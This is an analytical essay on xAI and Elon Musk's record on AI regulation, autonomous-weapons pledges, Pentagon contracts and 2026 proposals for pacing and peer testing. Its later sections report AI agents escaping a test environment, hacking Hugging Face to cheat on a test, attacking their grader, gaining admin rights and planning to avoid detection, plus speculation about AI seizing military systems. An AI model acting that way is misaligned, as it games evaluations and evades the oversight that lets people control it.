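On 31 July xAI said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU AI Act's code of practice because it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It refused to sign the other two chapters, saying that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were too broad, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three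 chapters. Meta signed none, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

xAI gave up little by signing. The Act's safety duties applied to it either way, and the code offered an easier way to meet them. For the same reason it gained little by refusing the other chapters, since it must still show the EU that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. But xAI could choose which chapters to sign, and it chose the one about the kind of danger Musk warns of. The code may also have prompted xAI's first model card and its overdue risk framework, which followed less than three weeks later.

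### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since the start of 2022, with no exemption for small companies. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that a summary must address, including where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law does not require a list of individual works, so an illustrator could learn which datasets xAI had used but probably not whether they contained one of her drawings.

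xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. xAI pleaded three constitutional grounds:

- Free speech: by demanding a summary, the state is compelling xAI to speak.
- Property: xAI's choice of data is a trade secret, and forcing the company to publish it amounts to taking property without paying for it.
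- Due process: the law is too vague about how much a developer has to reveal.

xAI added on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that the summaries are plain facts about a product, which help people compare AI systems and judge where their biases might come from. It also said that xAI had not named a single trade secret it would have to publish.

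Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction against California's training data disclosure law on 4 March 2026. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

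The law applies in the meantime, and xAI has posted a disclosure. According to Popular AI, the disclosure names only broad categories of data, such as public internet data and third-party material, much as OpenAI's does. If that is enough for California, xAI has revealed very little and its trade-secret claims look exaggerated. But California has not said that it is enough, so the complaint that the law is vague has some force.

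The appeal could affect laws well beyond the one on training data. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law closely fits that reason. Bernal applied a milder test, and California wants an even milder one. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free speech ruling for xAI could endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which require frontier developers to disclose safety information. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, but judges there might find it persuasive.

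Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who expects California to win and whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that one could plausibly say "xAI doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period". But lawyers routinely ask for the legal test that best suits their client, so xAI may only be trying to protect its data. Still, it could have relied on its arguments about property and vagueness, which pose less of a threat to other laws. It would have had good reason to do so if it cared much about keeping the safety laws.

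Musk told Rishi Sunak in 2023 that insight into AI would be valuable even without firm rules. AB 2013 gives the public and the government a little of that insight, and xAI is trying to block the law. Musk could answer that he meant insight into dangerous abilities, and that a confidential report to a regulator would not help his competitors. That distinction is reasonable and supports xAI's trade secrets argument. It is harder to reconcile with the company's free speech argument, which could also be used against laws that require companies to disclose dangerous abilities.

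### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. Developers of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", explain to customers and the public how they did so, and report problems to the state attorney general. Each violation could have cost $20,000. The legislature had already delayed the law once, to 30 June 2026.

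xAI sued on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that the law would cover Grok because recruiters can use it to screen job applicants and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. It makes four constitutional arguments:

- Free speech: the law would force Grok to express Colorado's views, particularly on race.
- Interstate commerce: xAI has no office in Colorado, but the law would apply wherever its model affected a Colorado resident.
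- Vagueness: the law does not properly define terms such as "historical discrimination".
- Equal protection: the law forbids some unequal treatment but exempts treatment meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The equal protection argument has a clear basis in the law's text, which contains that exemption. The free speech argument seems overstated, because Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, and the duty concerned decisions about people, not what Grok tells a user about history or politics.

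xAI also describes Grok in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It says that Grok answers to "only evidence and reason", free of ideology. But to claim free speech protection it needs Grok's answers to count as its own expression, so it explains at length that developers make value judgments at every stage of building a model. As evidence that its rivals' models are biased, it cites a blogger who asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to fill up the car. Only Grok said to drive. xAI put the other answers down to "some form of eco-bias", though the other chatbots more likely just missed the point of the question.

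The argument about interstate commerce is awkward for Musk because he had endorsed SB 1047, which would also have covered developers outside California. The complaint differs even more from what he told the governors in 2017, when he wanted a regulator that could hold back the whole industry. xAI now used the race to build AI as a reason not to regulate it, objecting that Colorado was putting its own preferences above "the national economic and security imperative of American AI dominance".

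That language came from the Trump administration. The president's December 2025 order against state AI laws had singled out Colorado's as one that might force models to give false answers, and had set up a task force to sue states. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join xAI's case, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department made the equal protection argument and objected to both the exemption for diversity and the duty to prevent unintentional discrimination.

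xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked for a pause. On 27 April a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reported that Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, so no court had to decide who was right.

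The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 and is narrower (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Companies must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them. Anyone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation and correct wrong data.

xAI can take some of the credit for the repeal, though it is unclear how much. It says that no bill to amend the law was before the legislature when it sued, and the replacement passed within five weeks. But the governor had expressed reservations when he signed the original, and Weiser, the man xAI was suing, had called it "really problematic" in 2025. Other businesses disliked it too, and some still object to its successor. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that the state's draft rules go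 further than the new law, and asks for at least a year to comply.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

xAI's third lawsuit is the hardest to defend. Minnesota banned technology that adds realistic "intimate parts" to an image that did not show them, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. It was the first state to do so, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). xAI sued on 27 July 2026, about half a year after Grok had undressed women and children on X. It argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad, meaning that it bans lawful images along with abusive ones.

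xAI's overbreadth argument may have merit, since a badly drafted ban on abuse can also cover harmless pictures, but the judge did not consider whether it was likely to succeed. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed to go to court. The court also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" in Minnesota's favour. xAI appealed the same day.

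### State laws on frontier models

xAI has taken a different approach to California's SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the law uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Its main duties fall on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, passed $500 million in the previous year. xAI is big enough to meet both conditions. A developer of this size has to write a safety framework, publish it and put it into practice.

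xAI published its framework on time, with a date of 31 December 2025. Whether it follows the framework matters more. When xAI released a model that failed its own honesty limit in August 2025, it broke only a voluntary policy. Under SB 53, ignoring a published framework can be a breach of the law. A vague promise is harder to break than a number, so xAI probably also reduced its legal risk when it dropped its numerical limits in June 2026.

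It is unclear whether xAI supported or opposed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, which adds independent audits. SpaceX's warning to investors about the California and New York laws is weak evidence of opposition, because such warnings are routine.

### Does the pattern hold?

The hypothesis fits most of the record. xAI signed the European chapter on safety and published the framework that SB 53 requires, but it refused the chapters on transparency and copyright and sued over training data and discrimination. Minnesota's law is an exception because it doesn't concern copyright, disclosure or discrimination. A better description is that xAI accepts rules about how it manages severe risks and opposes rules about what Grok learns from or produces.

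That is compatible with what Musk has said. He has asked for regulation because AI might destroy humanity, and someone who believes that can still think Colorado's law was badly written. He has also argued since 2023 that forcing an AI to say false things is dangerous, so he may sincerely see the Colorado case as a matter of safety. The Minnesota case is harder to explain this way.

Critics say xAI accepts the rules that burden it least. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own safety limits, and the European chapter gave xAI an easier way to meet duties it already had. Rules about data and outputs affect the product itself, and could expose xAI to copyright claims or stop it from offering features that users want. No catastrophic-risk law has yet forced xAI to delay or withdraw a model. SB 1047 might have done so, and Musk's support for it is the best evidence against the critics' explanation.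 But Newsom vetoed the bill, so xAI never had to comply with it.

xAI's main rivals do not show the same pattern. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 but signed the whole European code, including the copyright chapter that xAI rejected. Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply with AB 2013 while xAI fought it, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the law. Meta was less cooperative than xAI in Europe. Rivals do go to court over other kinds of rules. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a judge turned down requests from Meta, Google and TikTok in cases against California's attorney general.

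xAI's rivals may dislike these laws even though they comply with them. If xAI wins its appeal over AB 2013, OpenAI and Anthropic could also use the precedent, without paying for the lawsuit or being criticized for it.

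## Autonomous weapons: the pledges and the Pentagon contracts

xAI has accepted some rules about severe risks and fought most others in court. On weapons, Musk himself once went further and asked for an international ban. Between 2015 and 2018 he signed three public texts against weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's involvement. Since 2025 xAI has supplied AI to the American military, and in 2026 it and SpaceX reportedly competed to build software for swarms of drones.

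### The texts Musk signed

In July 2015, six months after the letter on AI research, AI and robotics researchers called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The letter defines autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles, and drones whose targets a person chooses, so a defence contractor could sign it without giving up most of its business.

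The researchers worried most that autonomous weapons would be cheap. They expected armies to mass-produce the weapons, which need no rare materials, as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and expected terrorists and dictators to get them next. They thought a global arms race would be almost certain once any major military power pushed ahead with developing them.

Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reproduces part of the signature list and places Musk among the "other endorsers" rather than the AI researchers. Stop Killer Robots (2015) also names him. Both give his affiliations as SpaceX, Tesla and SolarCity, but he signed as an individual.

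On 20 August 2017, more than 100 founders of AI and robotics companies wrote to a United Nations body that negotiates limits on conventional weapons. They described themselves as "companies building the technologies" that others might turn into weapons, and asked governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) lists Musk as founder of SpaceX and co-founder of Tesla. The founders wrote on behalf of their companies, so this is the closest that SpaceX or Tesla came to signing any of the three texts.

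The founders did not use the word "ban" in the letter. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than the accompanying press release, which asked for "a ban on their use internationally". The main evidence that Musk explicitly supported a ban is therefore the 2015 letter.

About two weeks after the letter to the UN, Musk wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. This worry went beyond autonomous weapons, since two countries racing for better AI could frighten each other into war even if people controlled every weapon.

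In July 2018 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. The signatories agreed that the decision to kill "should never be delegated to a machine" and called on governments to pass strong laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Since there were no such laws yet, they promised to "neither participate in nor support" the weapons' "development, manufacture, trade, or use". According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), the people involved had never before pledged individually not to develop these weapons.

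More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge when the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced it. Musk is on the list of individuals. Google DeepMind is on the list of organisations, but SpaceX, Tesla and OpenAI are not. The list includes a "TeslaVision Corporation", which is not the car maker's name. Fortune (2018) described Musk as a member of the institute's board.

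### Grok enters the military

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also received awards. According to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), the four companies were to help the department develop ways to use AI in important national security missions. Musk had left his government job about six weeks earlier.

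In January 2026 Musk hosted Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, at SpaceX's base in Texas. Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the department's AI service for its staff, later that month. Google's Gemini was already available there to about three million people. Hegseth also promised that the leading AI models would "very soon" be on all of the department's networks, including classified ones.

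Hegseth then set conditions for every supplier, according to *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, published by the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department). "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," he said. Models had to come "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". He welcomed Grok in the same speech, so xAI presumably accepted these conditions.

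The word "lawful" does not rule out much, because American policy regulates autonomous weapons without prohibiting them. That policy may also change. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (June 2026) announces that Trump has told Hegseth to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon, xAI's customer, is therefore rewriting one of the main rules that limit its own use of Grok.

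Hegseth described military AI as a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting an AI to do what people intend). He said the department would treat obstacles in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". He wanted the department to "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and accelerate like hell", a method he credited to Musk. The Department of War (2026) had issued its AI strategy a few days earlier, on 9 January, under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".

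Hegseth was describing the kind of national contest that Musk had once thought most likely to start a world war, and he thanked Musk for joining it. Musk is not responsible for what a guest says, and his own remarks that day were about making Star Trek real.

How the military has used Grok is less clear. Caffier (2026), in *Using Grok to Bomb Iran and the Twisted Dream of Causing Death*, wrote that the military had used it in the bombing of Iran, during the war that ended in June. If so, that use would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon that Musk signed if Grok chose targets that a weapon then attacked with no one checking, but not if it summarised intelligence for an officer who picked the targets.

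### The drone-swarm contest

In February 2026, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and xAI had entered a secretive Pentagon contest to produce voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Singh, writing for Reuters, could not verify the story, and neither the two companies nor the Pentagon unit involved immediately responded to questions.

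According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the Pentagon launched the contest in January with $100 million in prize money and planned for it to last six months. One of the two organisers was the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which has taken over part of a Biden-era programme to field thousands of autonomous single-use drones.

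Bloomberg made Musk's earlier position sound broader than it was when it called the entry a departure for him, saying he had "argued against making 'new tools for killing people'". The phrase about new tools comes from a sentence in the 2015 letter about how AI could protect civilians without creating such tools, and the signatories wanted to ban only offensive weapons outside human control.

Whether a voice-controlled swarm falls under that ban depends on the order it is given. Suppose an officer tells 50 drones to fly to a bridge and send back pictures. Nobody would call that a lethal autonomous weapon. If he gives them the coordinates of a particular tank to attack, a person has still chosen the target. But if he tells them to destroy any enemy vehicles they find in a valley, the drones have to identify the enemy vehicles and select which ones to hit, so they are selecting and engaging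 targets even though a person gave the order. A military that wants one soldier to control many drones has a reason to want this last ability, because nobody can choose targets for 50 drones at once.

### Project Meridian

Musk's most direct involvement began on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump's White House meeting on AI. That day, Hegseth named him, the weapons maker Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a study of the future of warfare. Demarest (2026), in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*, called the appointment Musk's first official role advising the administration since he left the Department of Government Efficiency.

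Hegseth's memo lists AI, autonomy and robotics among the fields that will change how wars are fought. According to *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026), the leaders are to identify the weapons and technologies that troops will need and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. They must deliver a public report with a classified annex by 28 January 2027.

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in the same speech. Turse (2026) reports in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* that Hegseth wants "mass drones" and other autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in large numbers. The 2015 signatories feared something close to this when they compared autonomous weapons to Kalashnikovs. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Turse that the command was meant to avoid the oversight that such systems "so desperately need".

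Musk also has a financial interest in what Meridian recommends. SpaceX already launches many of the country's national security satellites. McQue and Bowman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that SpaceX and Luckey's company, Anduril, could benefit from the study's advice on autonomous weapons.

### Did Musk break a pledge?

Most of what Musk signed was not a promise, so it has to be judged clause by clause:

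- **The ban (2015).** Musk asked governments to act and promised nothing about his own companies. Later military work can't break a request, though it can show that he no longer cares much about it.
- **The appeal to the United Nations (2017).** The founders offered the diplomats technical advice and made no other commitment. Musk didn't break this either.
- **Never delegating the decision to kill (2018).** This is a statement of belief. Selling Grok to the military is consistent with it if people make every decision to kill, but under Hegseth's conditions that is up to the military.
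- **Strong laws against the weapons (2018).** Musk joined in asking for these. He does not appear to have pressed for them during his months in government.
- **No manufacture, trade or use (2018).** There is no public evidence that SpaceX or xAI has made, sold or used a weapon that selects its own targets.
- **No part in or support for development (2018).** This is the clause that Musk's recent work puts in doubt.
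- **The invitation to companies (2018).** The signatories asked technology companies to join them. Musk ran two, and neither is on the list.

Musk's pledge not to participate in developing these weapons still binds him at SpaceX, even though the company did not sign it. A chief executive participates in what his company builds, especially when he controls most of the votes.

Supplying Grok did not break the promise to stay out of developing autonomous weapons. A language model that drafts reports and answers questions is a general tool, like a lorry that an army buys to carry food. Supplying it would break the promise if xAI adapted Grok to choose targets, or knew that the military was using it that way and kept supplying it. xAI probably gave up its best means of preventing that use when it accepted a rule against limits on lawful uses.

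The contest is harder to excuse because the companies would be writing software to control military drones. If Bloomberg's report is right and the software lets drones choose people, or vehicles with people in them, as targets, Musk broke his pledge. He did not break it if the drones only scout or if a person approves each target. The public reports do not show which is the case.

The word "support" in the pledge matters most for Meridian. Musk could recommend that a person approve every lethal strike, which would make his role compatible with the pledge and might even do some good. But he agreed to help decide which weapons the country should develop, for a defense secretary who wants large numbers of autonomous ones. If the report recommends weapons that select human targets themselves, Musk will have broken the pledge plainly and in public.

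Musk does not appear to have explained how his military work fits with what he signed. A defender could say that governments never agreed on a ban, the arms race has since started, and the United States would be foolish to leave these weapons to China. This is the counterweight argument applied to war. It is a serious reason for a country to build the weapons, but a poor one for Musk to ignore the pledge, which the signatories made because no law banned such weapons. A signatory who now thinks the promise was a mistake can withdraw it and explain why.

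### Other companies

Musk is not the only signatory whose company works with the military. Demis Hassabis signed all three texts, and Google DeepMind joined the 2018 pledge as an organisation, which none of Musk's companies did. Google nevertheless supplies Gemini to the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records obtained through a lawsuit to describe close ties between the military and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If selling a general model broke the pledge, Hassabis would be as responsible as Musk for breaking it.

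Google, by contrast, withdrew from the drone contest even though its proposal was among the successful ones. It told the government of its decision on 11 February. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports, based on records Bloomberg saw, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Five days after Google withdrew, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and xAI were competing.

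Anthropic, which was founded after Musk signed the pledge, told the Pentagon in early 2026 that it would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which marks it as a threat to national security. *Beware the Rise of the 'Pentagon-Silicon Complex'* (Wright, 2026) reports that a federal court upheld the label in the autumn, though the wider legal dispute continues.

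Yet Anthropic had also submitted a proposal to the drone contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon about those limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). It presumably thought it could contribute to a swarm without letting the drones decide whom to kill. SpaceX and xAI may have thought the same, so their entry alone does not prove that Musk broke his word. But Anthropic stated a limit publicly and kept to it when the government punished the company for it. xAI does not appear to have set any such limit on Grok, although Musk had promised in writing to stay away from these weapons.

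## 2026: the call for slower development and the proposal that rivals test each other

Two months before Hegseth gave him a part in Project Meridian, Musk began urging AI companies to check one another's models before release. By then he knew that xAI was behind. In early July he admitted that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and said that no other company had released a model as good as Anthropic's best (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

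### July: a standards body and an interview

On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body", which the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. It would test models before release for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) notes that the reviews could later become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. Musk and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, publicly endorsed the idea, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*.

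In an interview with The Economist recorded on 20 July, Musk described a looser arrangement. He wanted the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and to give each other a week or two of early access to new models. That way "competitors can keep each other honest". He thought the government should act only if a company had flagged a security problem and nobody was fixing it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He wanted to start "immediately", and said even six months was a long time to wait.

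He distrusted government reviewers because he thought an official without "a deep technical understanding" would struggle to judge whether a model was safe to release. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Musk had held up as an example since 2017, faces the same difficulty with aircraft and deals with it by employing engineers.

The interview is reasonably consistent with Musk's endorsement of Hassabis's plan, since a body staffed by experts would answer his complaint about officials. The two conflict only over Hassabis's proposal that reviews eventually become compulsory. The endorsement is much harder to reconcile with the Wall Street Journal's report that Musk privately advised Trump to reject the plan because it would give the three leading laboratories too much influence. If that account is right, Musk helped to defeat a regulator he had publicly supported. Hassabis had proposed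 industry funding from the start, and Musk does not appear to have withdrawn his endorsement or suggested a different way of running the body.

Musk recorded the interview before OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal test. He had therefore proposed peer testing before the incident became public, though the incident later became his main example. Two months after losing his lawsuit, he also accepted that he and Sam Altman would have to cooperate, saying, "if we have to talk, we'll talk."

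Part of what Musk wanted already existed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which xAI does not belong. But the members do not show each other unreleased models, so early access to them would have been new.

### Amodei's essay

By September, some of the laboratories' own researchers were warning about AI's dangers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of rushing towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next ten years above 10%, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026).

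On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that models could improve faster than anyone's ability to control them. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the whole internet.

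His plan had three steps, which could overlap:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
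3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, without assuming that anyone will keep to them unchecked.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the danger, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he warned that if democracies alone slowed down and lost more time than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

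He saw little value in a pause in 2023, when Musk signed the letter asking for one. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers by studying them.

About an hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it on X and added "Dario is right". At half past twelve, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). That evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk's reply was the least specific of the three, and the only one that could have meant Amodei was right only about the danger.

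### What Musk meant by "Dario is right"

Many reporters took Musk to be supporting a slowdown. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) is typical. This was a natural reading, given the title of the essay Musk was replying to.

Musk gave a narrower explanation on Monday 14 September, when he spoke by video to the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. The host asked whether he had meant that Amodei was right about the harm AI could do or about the regulation it needed. According to 李, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, an abridged Chinese translation of the interview, Musk replied that he had perhaps said too much. He said he had tried to clarify the post on X, but far fewer people had seen the follow-up. He had meant that AI had become very dangerous, and that the risk could grow exponentially unless companies got better at safety. 澎湃新闻 also reported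 that he did not accept all of Amodei's plan.

The host offered Musk a choice between the diagnosis and the remedy, and he picked the diagnosis without rejecting pacing. It would therefore be wrong to call him an opponent of Amodei's plan or to list him among the people who asked for slower development. In 2023 he had signed a request for a pause of a stated length on training models above a stated level. His 2026 post committed him to much less, and it doesn't show whether he would accept a limit on xAI's own work.

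Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the same conference that AI safety was an engineering problem, and that the industry should focus on building the technology safely instead of slowing down. Musk is far more frightened of AI than Huang is, but nothing Musk said that day conflicted with Huang's advice.

Musk said he was frightened by what the agents had done. By his account, they had attacked Hugging Face for a week and obtained administrator rights on OpenAI's servers before OpenAI noticed. Their recorded reasoning showed them planning how to avoid detection. He concluded that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its restrictions. When the host asked how hacking would lead to everybody dying, Musk suggested that an AI could take control of military systems and launch a weapon. The host objected that those systems aren't connected to the internet, and Musk replied that they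 presumably still got software updates. About two weeks later, he agreed to help the Pentagon decide which autonomous systems to buy next.

The Chinese accounts disagree about who made one of the sharpest remarks of the interview, that it is absurd to tell people AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they would like. 澎湃新闻 attributes the remark to Musk, as a jibe at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 李's version, which sets out the conversation speaker by speaker and is probably more reliable, the host says it and Musk lets it pass. If Musk did say it, the remark also applied to him, since he has put the risk at 10% to 20% and SpaceX had raised $75 billion from investors in June.

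### How peer testing would work

Musk spent most of his time on AI at the summit explaining peer testing. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as participants, along with "three or four" leading Chinese companies, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026) adds that he wanted to extend the system worldwide soon and considered Chinese participation essential. He had likewise told Rishi Sunak in 2023 that it was essential to invite China to the British AI safety summit.

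Before releasing a model, a developer would let the other companies use it through an API, which would let them send it questions and receive its answers without getting a copy of the model. Each rival would then run its own safety tests, which might check whether the model would help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, or whether it deliberately deceived people.

Musk's main argument was that developers can't see their own mistakes, just as writers miss errors in their own manuscripts. "Instead of grading your own homework," he said, "you would at least have competitors grading your homework". He also worried that developers tune a model to particular tests until it learns to pass them without becoming safer, which is harder to do when the model faces several sets of unfamiliar tests. xAI had shown why outside testing matters in 2025, when it chose a single honesty test, set itself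 a lenient pass mark and released a model that missed it.

The host asked whether companies would use the tests to steal from each other. Musk answered that every action would be logged, so it would be easy to spot a rival copying the model by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He also suggested publishing the testing tools so that more companies could use them.

Under Musk's proposal, the testers could warn of dangers but not stop a release, and the developer would decide how to respond. In July he had reserved government intervention for problems that nobody was fixing, and in September he said Congress might one day create a regulator.

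| | Who checks | What they can examine | What happens if they find a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Models before release | Voluntary at first; binding rules might follow |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Independent outsiders | Models, training methods and safety practices, continuously | They report it; Amodei wants governments to make the access compulsory |
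| Musk's peer testing | Rival developers | A finished model, through an API, for a week or two | They raise the alarm; the developer decides |

Musk compared his system to film ratings. Hollywood studios faced the threat of government censorship and set up their own ratings through their trade association, the MPAA, which reduced the pressure for a law. He thought AI companies could do the same now, without waiting for the United Nations to meet.

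The comparison with film ratings suits Hassabis's plan better than Musk's, because an industry-funded board rates all the films rather than studios rating each other's. Cinemas enforce the ratings by turning children away or refusing to show unrated films. Nobody would enforce the results of peer testing unless large customers or cloud companies refused to use models that rivals had criticised. A film with the wrong rating also does limited damage. Musk drew this distinction in 2017, when he said that society could tolerate late regulation of cars and drugs, but not of AI.

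### Objections to peer testing

Rivals have poor incentives to grade each other honestly. A company about to launch its own model would profit from delaying a competitor's, so it might exaggerate what it finds. Over time, rivals are perhaps more likely to be too lenient. If xAI tests a new OpenAI model in March and has to submit Grok to OpenAI in April, both companies have a reason to hold back criticism. The public would also know that testers stood to gain from an alarm, and might ignore a true one.

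Using several testers helps with this, because a fault that six companies find independently is harder to dismiss as self-serving than one company's complaint. A tester who kept quiet about a fault that the other five reported would look foolish. Publishing the tests, as Musk suggested, would let outsiders repeat them. These checks would work best for clear failures, such as a usable recipe for a nerve agent, and less well for judgements, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions.

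His answer about theft is only partly convincing. A thorough safety test and an attempt at distillation can look much the same in a log, because both involve asking thousands of varied questions and saving the answers. Logs would also show copying only after it had happened. Even testers who copied nothing would learn how good a competitor's next model is and roughly when it is coming. This is especially sensitive with Chinese companies. An API would not give them the model itself, but Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported that experts doubted Trump and Xi Jinping would agree even on a broad AI deal between governments at their meeting the following week.

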